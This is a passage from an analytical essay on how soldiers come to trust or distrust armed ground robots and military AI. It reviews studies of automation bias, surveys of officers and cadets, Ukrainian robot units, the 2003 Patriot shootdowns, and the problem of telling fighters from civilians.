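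Participants who saw the robot make a mistake trusted it less and expected it to be less reliable, however much of its reasoning they had seen. Their ratings slowly recovered if it made no more mistakes, but they remained less confident in their own judgement of the robot than people who had never seen a mistake. They also considered the unreliable robot less intelligent, less likeable and less safe. Seeing more of the robot's reasoning increased trust only when it was collecting or filtering information.

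The experiment compared versions of the robot that gave some explanation with versions that gave more, so it does not show that explanations are useless. The participants were also watching a simulation in which they could not get hurt.

An explanation can succeed even if it lowers trust. Without one, an operator might blame a mistake on bad light and send the robot out again.

Soldiers often have to judge a robot by what others tell them about its tests. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) examined how such information affected 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had a few seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and others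 that the testing and training were still in progress.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6 per cent after advice from one still in testing. It made almost no difference whether the source was an AI system or a person. Kahn and colleagues take the greater influence of tested sources as a sign of well-judged trust. It would be if those sources were right more often, but the accuracy of the advice in the experiment was random, which the cadets could not have known. The result suggests that a manufacturer's claims about testing could increase soldiers' trust whether or not the weapon had improved.

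The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of 516 trials, less than half the rate among members of the public of similar age and education. They reportedly rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent, but that figure probably overstates their distrust. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet, but 516 is roughly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. Many of the supposed rejections may therefore be cases in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. Identifying aircraft in pictures is also much simpler than judging what a man in a doorway is holding.

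### How officers weigh harm to civilians

In early 2019, more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy answered questions about going into combat alongside robots with four increasing levels of independence (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020, *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*). If a person controlled the robot's every function, 3.3 per cent of the trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with it. This rose to 6 per cent if the robot could carry out some preprogrammed functions by itself. If it could make preprogrammed decisions about using force in set areas, 51.7 per cent were still at least somewhat willing to deploy with it.

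The fourth robot was an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. About 47 per cent of the trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with it, including half of those in the air force, 48.2 per cent in the army and 41.9 per cent in the navy. Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a significant majority would not deploy with it, but there is a majority in their figures only if the undecided count as opponents.

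Civilian harm was among the trainees' main concerns. Between 83 and 89 per cent said it was important that robots might reduce harm to civilians, Australian forces and allied forces, but fewer than 12 per cent said the same of enemy combatants. That is worrying, because enemy soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender are also entitled to protection. Among the risks, more than 86 per cent considered targeting accuracy important, 83 per cent safety, 75.5 per cent loss of human control and 59.4 per cent accountability problems.

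Nearly all the trainees were between 18 and 24, and they were judging imaginary robots. They could also rate everything as important. Their answers do not show what they would do if protecting civilians put their own soldiers in more danger.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an experiment that required senior US officers to make such trade-offs. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the US military draws its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war, and rated their trust in it from "strong distrust" to "strong trust". The descriptions combined nine features at random, including the technology's precision, its autonomy, the number of civilian casualties and the number of US soldiers it saved. Because the combinations were random,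 Lushenko could estimate how much each feature changed trust.

Civilian casualties had the largest effect on trust. Going from at most two casualties to the highest number in the descriptions lowered trust by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, or more than one point on the original five-point scale. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by about 0.1 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with control shared between person and machine. The officers especially distrusted fully autonomous technology used for strikes. Trust differed little between technology that operated on the ground, in the air and in space.

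The descriptions ranged from almost no civilian casualties to a very large number, while precision was never lower than moderate, so these numbers do not show that officers care three times as much about civilians as about precision. A less precise weapon might have reduced trust more. Before giving their rating, the officers also learned how many civilians had died, which a squad leader cannot know when deciding whether to send in a robot.

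One officer wanted precision above 95 per cent for strike systems without an accountable human. Another would accept civilian casualties if the technology saved at least as many US soldiers, though the proportionality rule sets no such ratio.

Lushenko's commentary *Trust but verify* says the sample was nearly 100 officers and does not represent the US military as a whole. It also describes a second survey, in which nearly 500 cadets training at university to become officers trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. The cadets were also more willing to accept lower accuracy, particularly if the technology contributed a great deal to the mission. Age, experience or training could explain the difference. The cadets' greater trust may not be good for residents, since lower accuracy would mean more attacks on the wrong people.

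### What soldiers asked for

Researchers at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, where the US Army develops weapons, wanted to give engineers the views of likely users. For *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, between December 2023 and September 2024, some in person after field exercises and others online. In four separate questionnaires, 88 people answered open questions about autonomous weapons, 140 rated statements about battlefield robots, and groups of 22 and 10 said how high an AI system's confidence would have to be before they acted on its output.

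Soldiers' opinions on autonomous weapons ranged from absolute refusal to full acceptance of the machine's decisions. Most were more comfortable with AI that found and identified targets than with AI that attacked them. They expected robots to make a unit more lethal and reduce its workload, but did not consider them possible teammates or substitutes for human fighters. They also thought they would have to stay close to an autonomous weapon and watch it carefully, which would use up some of the labour it was meant to save.

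Many of the soldiers' worries, such as bad weather, flat batteries, weight and breakdowns, would apply to any equipment. They also wanted an autonomous weapon to tell targets from everyone else, show its status and how it had reached its conclusions, and let them stop it in an emergency before it hit friendly troops or civilians. They asked for its success and failure rates on similar missions. Decision-makers in particular wanted to try the weapon themselves in many difficult conditions. If they couldn't, they preferred to hear from soldiers who had used it. They also wanted test results from people with no stake in the outcome.

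That preference for first-hand knowledge fits what happened at Fort Carson, where a crewmate's experience may have counted for more than the gunnery scores. It also means a badly informed comrade could lead soldiers to distrust a good robot or trust a bad one.

Some soldiers wanted at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling friend from foe. Others wanted 100 per cent accuracy in identifying friendly forces and civilians, with no chance of friendly fire. But when the two smaller groups considered particular targets, they required an average AI confidence of only 70 to 80 per cent. If a system's stated confidence is accurate, about one in five of the labels it gives with 80 per cent confidence will be wrong. The soldiers may have assumed that someone would check before firing, or they may have read the percentage as a general rating of quality. Engineers would struggle to set a safe threshold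 from these answers.

Mezzacappa and colleagues warn against relying on such small groups. They acknowledge that some questions were hard to read and did not distinguish clearly enough between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons. The survey also does not rank civilian harm against other concerns. For some soldiers, avoiding civilian harm and keeping friendly troops safe were obstacles, but most were mainly concerned with practical matters such as reliability and ease of use.

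### Ukrainian crews and the pressure of need

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, calls it a serious problem that an officer can approve a weapon without trusting it. Soldiers in Ukraine have a strong reason to use robots even if they don't trust them, because the alternative is often to send a person into the same danger. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, links the demand for ground robots to a growing shortage of soldiers and to Russian drones that make supply routes deadly.

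Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a unit of armed ground robots, argues in LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks* that a robot should take a soldier's place whenever it can. In TechRadar's *'UGVs are the new future of warfare'*, he adds that robots belong wherever the risk to a human is high, because an infantryman's life is priceless. His argument requires only that losing a robot is better than losing a soldier, so the robot does not have to be especially reliable.

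Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”*, reports that robots near Kupiansk, in north-east Ukraine, used to complete 12 to 15 missions but now last only three or four. The commander blames mines and small drones that carry explosives. TechRadar reports lower losses, with 10 to 15 per cent of deployed robots lost in battle and many of those later repaired, but it may cover other places or count losses differently.

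A crew can sensibly send a robot out with ammunition even if they expect to lose it soon. The average robot costs about $30,000, or $50,000 with a heavy machine gun. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* quotes a description of one as "a hunk of iron sent to do the job". Some soldiers are more attached to their robots, like the one who wept over Scooby-Doo. The same odds of losing the robot matter more to a wounded soldier strapped to its back, who could die if it fails.

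Crews that have to use robots may also come to trust them as they get to know them. In *Невидимий страх для ворога*, a report on machine-gun robots by the Ukrainian television channel 24 Канал, a former infantryman with the callsign Khimik ("Chemist") recalls receiving a crude prototype in 2023. After successful tests, his unit set up its own workshop, where soldiers reprogram and refit the machines. New operators train for three to six weeks. According to the report, a robot called Rocky survived 30 hits and still brought out a wounded soldier. That is a good reason to trust Rocky, but such stories spread more easily than accounts of robots that failed.

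Khimik's brigade also uses robots for reconnaissance and clearing routes, according to Censor.NET's *Fighters of 5th Assault Brigade show ground robots in action on frontline*. One robot carries a machine gun so that its operator can shoot at drones lying in wait along the route. The gun protects the robot only if a person notices the threat and fires.

The robot that held a position for 45 days also depended on people. Kirichenko reports that it needed maintenance and more ammunition every 48 hours. According to LBC, a team more than two miles behind the front did this work, and the Russians never hit the robot or realised what was firing at them. The commander was therefore trusting the crew and its routine as well as the robot, and could discover faults every two days. The case is weak evidence that soldiers would trust a robot left alone for six weeks, or one that the enemy had found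 and was trying to destroy.

Ukraine's experience supports the idea that soldiers who need a robot can come to rely on it even when they have little trust that it will survive. Need may also help explain why Ukrainian crews use imperfect robots every day while US soldiers in Iraq left SWORDS unused. But the accounts come mostly from commanders, who have reasons to praise their units and equipment, and they do not include systematic measurements of the crews' trust. They also concern robots whose guns a person controls. A crew's willingness to lose one in four supply robots does not show that it would accept a robot that might choose the wrong target.

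The argument from need also leaves out civilians. In TechRadar's report, Elke Schwarz, who studies military technology at Queen Mary University, warns that fighting from a distance may make armed forces more willing to use force and that civilians could suffer most, though she recognises that Ukraine developed these tactics out of necessity. A unit short of infantry could send an armed robot into an inhabited street for the same reason that it sends a supply robot down a track. If the robot failed in the street, a resident could be killed, whereas on the track the unit might lose $30,000 and a load of ammunition.

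## Matching trust to what the robot can do

Soldiers need calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the robot's trustworthiness in each situation. A unit short of infantry may send an armed robot into an inhabited street it cannot handle, while another unit may leave a capable robot unused. Persuading soldiers to trust robots more would help the second unit but make the first more dangerous.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people rely on automated machines, describes two ways trust can fail to match what a machine can do. Trust can exceed the machine's abilities, which is overtrust, or fall short of them, which is undertrust, or "distrust" in Lee and See's term. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overtrusted a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the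 opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See also describe how precisely trust matches a machine's capability. Trust has good resolution if it changes about as much as the capability does. It has functional specificity if a soldier trusts a robot to find its way round rubble but not to tell a rifle from a pipe. It has temporal specificity if it adjusts as conditions change, such as when the light fades or the robot turns off an empty road into a crowd.

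Calibration depends on both trust and what the robot can do, but a trust rating measures only trust. The low ratings at Fort Carson could have reflected undertrust or a fair judgment of unfinished prototypes.

### A good average can hide two errors

Imagine a robot whose software labels people as armed or unarmed. On an open road the labels are right 95 per cent of the time. In a market, where stalls hide people's hands and many shoppers carry tools, they are right 70 per cent of the time. A soldier accepts 85 per cent of the labels in both places, with no idea which ones are wrong. For every 100 labels in each place, the results would be roughly these:

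| | Open road | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 5 | 30 |
| Labels the soldier accepts | 85 | 85 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 4 | 26 |
| Correct labels rejected | 14 | 11 |

The soldier undertrusts the robot on the road and overtrusts it in the market. On the road, the soldier rejects 14 correct labels to catch fewer than one wrong one, and in the market accepts about 26 of the 30 wrong labels. Combining the two places hides both errors, because the soldier's acceptance rate of 85 per cent looks almost perfectly calibrated to the software's overall accuracy of 82.5 per cent.

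An average could even lead trainers to make matters worse. If nine in ten of the labels came from the road, the software would be right 92.5 per cent of the time overall. The soldier would then appear to trust it too little, and a trainer who encouraged more trust would cause the soldier to miss more of its mistakes in the market.

Lowering the acceptance rate in the market to 70 per cent, to match the software's accuracy there, would not solve the problem either, because a soldier who chose labels at random would still accept 21 wrong ones. Accepting the right labels and rejecting the wrong ones protects people, so a useful test has to record separately, in each setting, the share of correct labels and the share of wrong labels that the soldier accepts. In this example the soldier accepts 85 per cent of both, so the soldier's judgement adds nothing. Labels that are 70 per cent accurate may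 also be too unreliable to use at all in a decision to shoot.

People seem to overlook differences in accuracy between machines. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes an experiment in which 161 students supervised four simulated aerial drones whose software labelled vehicles as enemy or friendly. For some students, one drone was right only 70 per cent of the time while the other three were always right. Those who received no information about accuracy gave all four drones similar trust ratings and checked their labels about equally often.

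### Following a robot that guesses

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how far people would follow a robot whose advice was worthless. They framed the task as drone flights over 12 places, some occupied by enemies and others by civilians. At each place, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either "enemy" or "ally". One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

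Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their minds before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed in half the trials, regardless of who was right. It had introduced itself as fallible, and it left the final decision to the participants. They never learned whether any of their answers were correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants could not protect civilians simply by never firing, because in the scenario surviving enemies would kill civilians.

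In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates worked with either a life-size humanoid robot in the room or a projection of it. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases. When it agreed, they almost never did. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent where the robot disagreed, which is close to chance. They also reversed 61.9 per cent of their decisions about whether to kill. The robot's physical presence made no difference.

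The second experiment moved the task online, with 423 American adults and three virtual robots: the same humanoid, a plain machine that spoke in the same way, and a machine that gave its verdicts in a text box. Participants reversed their answers in 67.3 per cent of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The humanlike manner made only a small difference. Participants reversed their answers in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with the text-box machine and 67.9 per cent of those with the humanoid. Ground robots look nothing like people, but that alone would not prevent soldiers from overtrusting them.

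The participants still used their own judgment. In both experiments they were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, and those who changed their answers had been less confident to begin with. They were also more reluctant to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse, which is mildly encouraging for civilian safety. Because the robot agreed with them half the time, accuracy fell roughly half as much over the whole task as it did when the robot disagreed.

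It is less clear that participants were unreasonable to follow the robot. They were trying to remember a symbol that had flashed past, and their partner claimed it could process such images. Someone who expects to be right 72 per cent of the time should defer to a partner who is right 90 per cent of the time. The only clue that the robot was guessing was how often it disagreed. A robot with 90 per cent accuracy would have disagreed with such a person in about four of the 12 trials, and this one disagreed in six, a difference few people would notice. On average, participants in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

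Holbrook and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that people will follow a confident machine they know almost nothing about, but weaker evidence about how soldiers will respond to a robot they have watched fail for weeks. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats, and they call for studies of people with relevant experience.

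Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with a task nearer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. As in the later study of West Point cadets, most participants could change their answer after advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and the advice was randomly right or wrong. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback before the ten real ones.

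Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure seems to include rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, which may be why it looks far lower than Holbrook's. If the adviser disagreed about half the time and participants rarely changed their answers otherwise, they gave way in about 45 per cent of disagreements.

People who knew a little about AI were more likely to switch their answers after AI advice than those who knew the least or the most. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 per cent and dropped to 16 per cent at the top. Among people who had done badly when practising, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than spoiling a right answer rose with AI background,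 from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

Many new operators would presumably be somewhere in the middle of that curve after a short course. But the study compared different people and did not train anyone, so an army cannot use it to work out how much training an operator would need to get past the peak.

Participants who trusted AI more than average were much more willing to follow a system described as extensively tested than one described as still in testing. The description made less difference to participants who trusted AI less. Even good test results may therefore do little to persuade soldiers who already distrust the technology.

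### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known military case of overtrust involves Patriot, a ground-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado on March 22, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing the pilot, according to FlightGlobal. The US Army Research Laboratory put such friendly-fire incidents at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in the war.

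The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the army had trained operators to trust Patriot's software and ran the system largely automatically. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very rare mistake was likely to happen eventually.

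Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* where the trust came from. Patriot's automatic mode used logic adapted from Safeguard, an earlier system for defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, where the sky was more crowded and the software was more likely to misidentify objects. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the army came away confident in it. There had been reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns.

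In Lee and See's terms, this was trust with poor temporal specificity. Soldiers had learned to trust Patriot against Scuds, and they kept that trust when many of the aircraft overhead were their own. By then, according to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else had "atrophied".

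Overtrust was only one cause. The Defense Science Board also blamed the equipment meant to identify friendly aircraft, which had already performed poorly in exercises, and weak communications that left batteries isolated.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to add a second check before firing by keeping the launchers on standby. The system could track a target but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On April 2, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed the F/A-18. A board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the army trained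 them to do.

### Whether a human veto protects civilians

Like Patriot, an armed robot could either need an operator's approval before each attack or choose attacks itself and let the operator stop them.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two errors that people make when they rely too much on a machine. They may follow a wrong instruction, or they may fail to act because the machine did not alert them. If a robot needs approval to fire, only the first error kills a civilian, because an operator who looks away or hesitates leaves the man with the pipe alive. If the robot fires unless stopped, the same hesitation kills him. Residents are therefore safer with a robot that needs approval, even if the operator and the software are identical.

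The advantage shrinks if operators approve whatever the software suggests. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft. They quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff is in practice fully automatic.

Suppose that all 30 wrong labels in the market mark civilians as armed. An operator who judged each person independently, with the accuracy of the students in Holbrook's first experiment, would recognise about 22 of them as civilians. If the operator then gave way to the software in 58 per cent of disagreements, the veto would still protect only about nine. The rates in this rough calculation come from a memory test and cannot predict what would happen in a real market, but the result illustrates why an army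 cannot work out the value of a veto from how well operators identify people on their own.

The calculation also assumes that the operator and the software make mistakes independently. An operator who sees only the robot's picture, already labeled, may well be fooled by the same shadow. A veto is more useful when the operator has information the software lacks, such as that a school on the corner has just let out, or a view of the pipe from the other side through a second camera.

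People can also be wrong when the machine is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Its Aegis combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. The navy had trained its sailors to put human judgement ahead of the system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita point out that this did not prevent the mistake. If the operator of a ground robot could order an attack on someone the software had marked as unarmed, civilians would have no protection from this kind of error. A robot that held fire unless the operator and the software both identified the target as lawful would give them some protection, but would also let more fighters escape.

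Time pressure may weaken a veto, but the experimental evidence on this is limited. Horowitz and Kahn gave people ten seconds per aircraft in the easier rounds and seven in the harder ones, and answers changed after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the effect of the shorter time cannot be isolated. In Holbrook's experiments, people could look at the final photograph for as long as they liked, and most still deferred to the machine. More time would not be enough if the operator could not use it to find out more.

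The military cases suggest a more practical problem, which is keeping operators alert when they rarely have to act. Hawley notes that stopping a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for people to take a direct part in every step. After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who has watched a robot guard a quiet street since dawn would be in a similar position if two men came out of a house.

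Operators of ground robots often have more time to decide than Patriot crews facing an incoming missile, because they can hold the robot in place while they take another look. They lose that time when soldiers beside the robot are in danger, or when one operator supervises several robots and has only a few seconds for each.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* ranks over-reliance first among the dangers of military human-machine teams. That ranking seems plausible but unproven for armed ground robots. The crews at Fort Carson had the opposite problem, under-reliance, and operators in Ukraine today mostly choose the targets themselves.

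### Ways to correct trust

A robot could show how uncertain it is. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested a similar idea with 45 students, who monitored a simulated ground robot travelling with a squad. One group saw only the robot's current condition, such as its battery and communications. The second also saw the dangers and advantages around it, such as shelling or easy terrain, which helped explain changes in its condition. The third saw all of this, plus a forecast of the robot's condition at the end of the route and which information was uncertain.

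On a scale from 11 to 77, the second group's trust in the robot rose from about 57 to 61 over the session. Trust fell slightly in the other two groups, from 55 to 53 in the first and from 61 to 60 in the third. The groups differed overall in how their trust changed, but no two groups differed significantly from each other. Boyce and colleagues had expected more information to bring more trust, but lower trust may have been better if the information really was uncertain. The experiment cannot settle this because it measured how much the students trusted the robot, not whether their trust matched its performance.

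The uncertainty the software shows also has to be accurate. If it displays 90 per cent confidence in the market but is right only 70 per cent of the time, the display will make soldiers trust the software too much. The American soldiers who wanted an average confidence of 70 to 80 per cent before acting would have acted on its 90 per cent labels.

Practice with feedback has somewhat better support. Shaw told half of the students how accurate each drone was and, after every answer, whether they had been right. When one drone was unreliable, these students trusted it less than the other three. But they performed only slightly better than students without this information, so they had not become much better at catching the drone's mistakes. Since Shaw gave the accuracy figures and the feedback together, it is unclear which changed their trust ratings.

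Feedback is also easier to give in a simulator than in a war. A drone operator in an experiment learns at once whether a vehicle was friendly. In combat, an operator who sees a man in a doorway may never find out what he was holding or whether he was a fighter, whether or not the operator fires. Months in combat could therefore make operators more confident without making their trust more accurate.

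The Patriot cases suggest that soldiers should train on the robot's failures, but the evidence for this is indirect. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite criticism that Patriot crews practised rote drills at the expense of judgement, and the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Neither tested whether crews who had seen more failures made better decisions. In the Army Research Laboratory's simulated squad, seeing the robot make a mistake lowered trust for some time afterwards. A soldier who saw the robot fail in the market might therefore stop trusting it on the road too, so training meant to correct too much trust in one setting could cause too little in another. Trainers would probably need to show the robot working and failing in several settings, so that soldiers learned where its labels were reliable.

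An army also can't simply pick suspicious people as operators. Lee and See describe a 1993 study in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may adjust better to what a machine can do. This was a single unexpected result, but it is a reason to test how operators behave as well as ask about their attitudes.

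Holbrook and colleagues propose having operators think before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. In an experiment they cite, such measures reduced overtrust in a system for planning healthy meals. But their own participants had already committed to an answer before the robot gave its advice, and they still deferred to it. Asking operators to write down a reason, such as "barrel visible", might work better than asking for a bare answer, because they would then have something to check the advice against, but this would also need testing.

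If soldiers' trust is hard to calibrate, a commander can directly limit how they rely on the robot. For example, the commander could switch off the armed-or-unarmed labels before the robot enters the market but leave its self-driving on. This does not require changing how much the soldiers trust the robot, but someone has to know in advance that the labels fail in the market.

### Measuring trust among soldiers

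In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop ways of ensuring that military AI systems are trustworthy, with particular attention to how people use them. The Picatinny Arsenal team that surveyed soldiers about autonomous weapons is responsible for measuring trust in armed systems. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes data from 114 soldiers at six events, mostly infantry working with small armed drones and a four-legged robot that carried a gun.

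The events ranged from a table-top wargame to live fire. In between, soldiers used the weapons in a virtual environment that reproduced the wargame's terrain and included mistakes the team had seen in exercises. Some soldiers filled in trust questionnaires before training, after training and after missions, which could show whether trust changed with experience. Researchers also lived alongside a unit for a month and recorded operators with body cameras and microphones. These methods could capture behaviour that a questionnaire would miss, such as an operator who says they trust a drone but keeps checking its work.

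The questionnaire asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" in tasks that could get someone killed, such as giving covering fire and avoiding friendly fire. The team analysed which answers went together and found four groups. Three made some sense: whether the system followed the mission plan and functioned properly, whether it seemed negligent or dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth was hard to explain because statements in favour of trust counted against it. The team concluded that this version might not clearly measure trust, and partly attributed this to confusing questions.

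Measuring calibration requires comparing soldiers' questionnaire answers with the weapon's actual performance in the same conditions, however good the questionnaire is. The virtual environment recorded soldiers' performance and how much they relied on the equipment. At the live-fire event, the team divided 18 soldiers into three groups that used an armed drone with differing degrees of success, which should make it possible to see whether trust followed performance. Mezzacappa and colleagues were still analysing the data and reported no calibration results.

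The equipment also had some unplanned failures. The drone exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot malfunctioned before it could fire live rounds at targets, and only four of the six soldiers training with it zeroed its gun and finished a round of practice.

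## Telling fighters from civilians on the ground

In the experiments on overtrust, the robot only had to choose between two labels, such as "enemy" and "ally". But before lawfully firing on a man in a doorway, a robot or its operator has to detect him, recognise whether the long object he is holding is a weapon, work out whether he is a fighter, notice if he is wounded or surrendering, and judge who else the shot might hit. Software does some of these steps well and others badly, and a manufacturer's accuracy figure for "target recognition" may cover only the easy ones.

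### What a sharper picture would settle

A problem is roughly one of perception, rather than context, if a sharper picture would solve it. Detecting a person is a perception problem, since the main obstacles are smoke, darkness and rubble. Telling a pipe from a rifle usually is too, and driving the robot a few metres to one side might be enough. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, thought robots might manage this even with the much weaker computer vision of the time, by looking for heat signatures the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar echo typical of a firearm.

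Software that looks for weapons finds armed people, not all of whom are fighters. *HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) describes a system that ignored this distinction. Its software analysed video from a remote-controlled robot and drew a red box around anyone with a gun, along with the percentage probability that the person was a terrorist. Anyone without a gun counted as a civilian. Because the system defined a probable terrorist as a human with a gun, a score of 97 per cent reflected only the software's confidence that it had detected a gun. Modern software would detect guns more reliably, but with the same definition it would still label armed civilians as probable terrorists.

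Whether a man carrying a rifle is a fighter depends on things a camera image may not show, such as who lives in the house, what he was doing an hour ago and whether the local fighters wear uniforms. Daniels and Williams (2020), in *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI*, noted a lack of research on how reliably software recognises certain kinds of human behaviour, and said that data capturing the subtleties of a particular place usually did not exist. Software has since become much better at describing what people in a video are doing, but an accurate description ("a man carries a rifle across a yard") does not establish whether he is a fighter.

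Judging who else is near a target requires both perception and context. A camera can count the people in the street but cannot see families sheltering in a cellar. Software could sometimes protect bystanders better than a person could, because it can react after the shot is fired. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a child walking into a building that a projectile is about to hit. If the projectile could detect the child and abort, it would prevent a death that the person who fired it no longer could.

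Residents also do things that engineers would not think to test for. In November 2026, two locals on bicycles found a Ukrainian combat robot stuck in mud near the Russian border and pulled it out with a rope (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border*). On camera, this could look like attempted theft, and a robot that treated anyone who touched it as an attacker might have shot them.

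### Four hard cases

Devitt applies a traditional philosophical definition of knowledge to these judgements. A soldier knows that someone is a civilian if the person is one, the soldier believes it, and the soldier has good grounds for the belief. Suppose the soldier sees the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières treating a man and concludes that he is a civilian. The soldier may be right, but only by luck, because the charity treats fighters too. Devitt also borrows a stricter test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, which requires that the soldier would have reached a different conclusion if the facts had been different.

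A farmer may carry a rifle to protect his animals. Software that relies on the rifle would label him a fighter whether or not he was one, so it fails Nozick's test. A soldier who has watched him feed his goats every morning for a month has better grounds for a judgement. Where nobody has that knowledge, Daniels and Williams explain, the law counts people of unknown status as civilians, so a system that cannot determine someone's status would need to check with an operator before doing anything that might cause that person disproportionate harm. Designers would also have to leave the operator enough time to answer.

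Even a perfect weapon detector can mistake a fighter for a civilian if he wears no uniform and keeps his weapon out of sight. Devitt lists several ways fighters conceal their status, including hiding their weapons, travelling with a child and feeding false information into intelligence networks. The remaining clues, such as a young man watching the patrol and making a phone call, also fit many residents. If the software treats these clues as proof, it will flag those residents too, but if it ignores them, the squad may walk past a man who is about to shoot.

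A robot's camera may clearly show a child carrying a box of ammunition. The law may allow an attack if the child is supplying a machine gun that is firing on the squad, but probably not if an adult has told the child to take the box home. Even a lawful attack might be wrong. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US soldier who writes about autonomous weapons. In Afghanistan, a little girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not target her, though a machine programmed to kill might have done so legally. Engineers could forbid a robot to fire on children, but it would then have to estimate people's ages, and an enemy who learned of the rule might send more children with ammunition.

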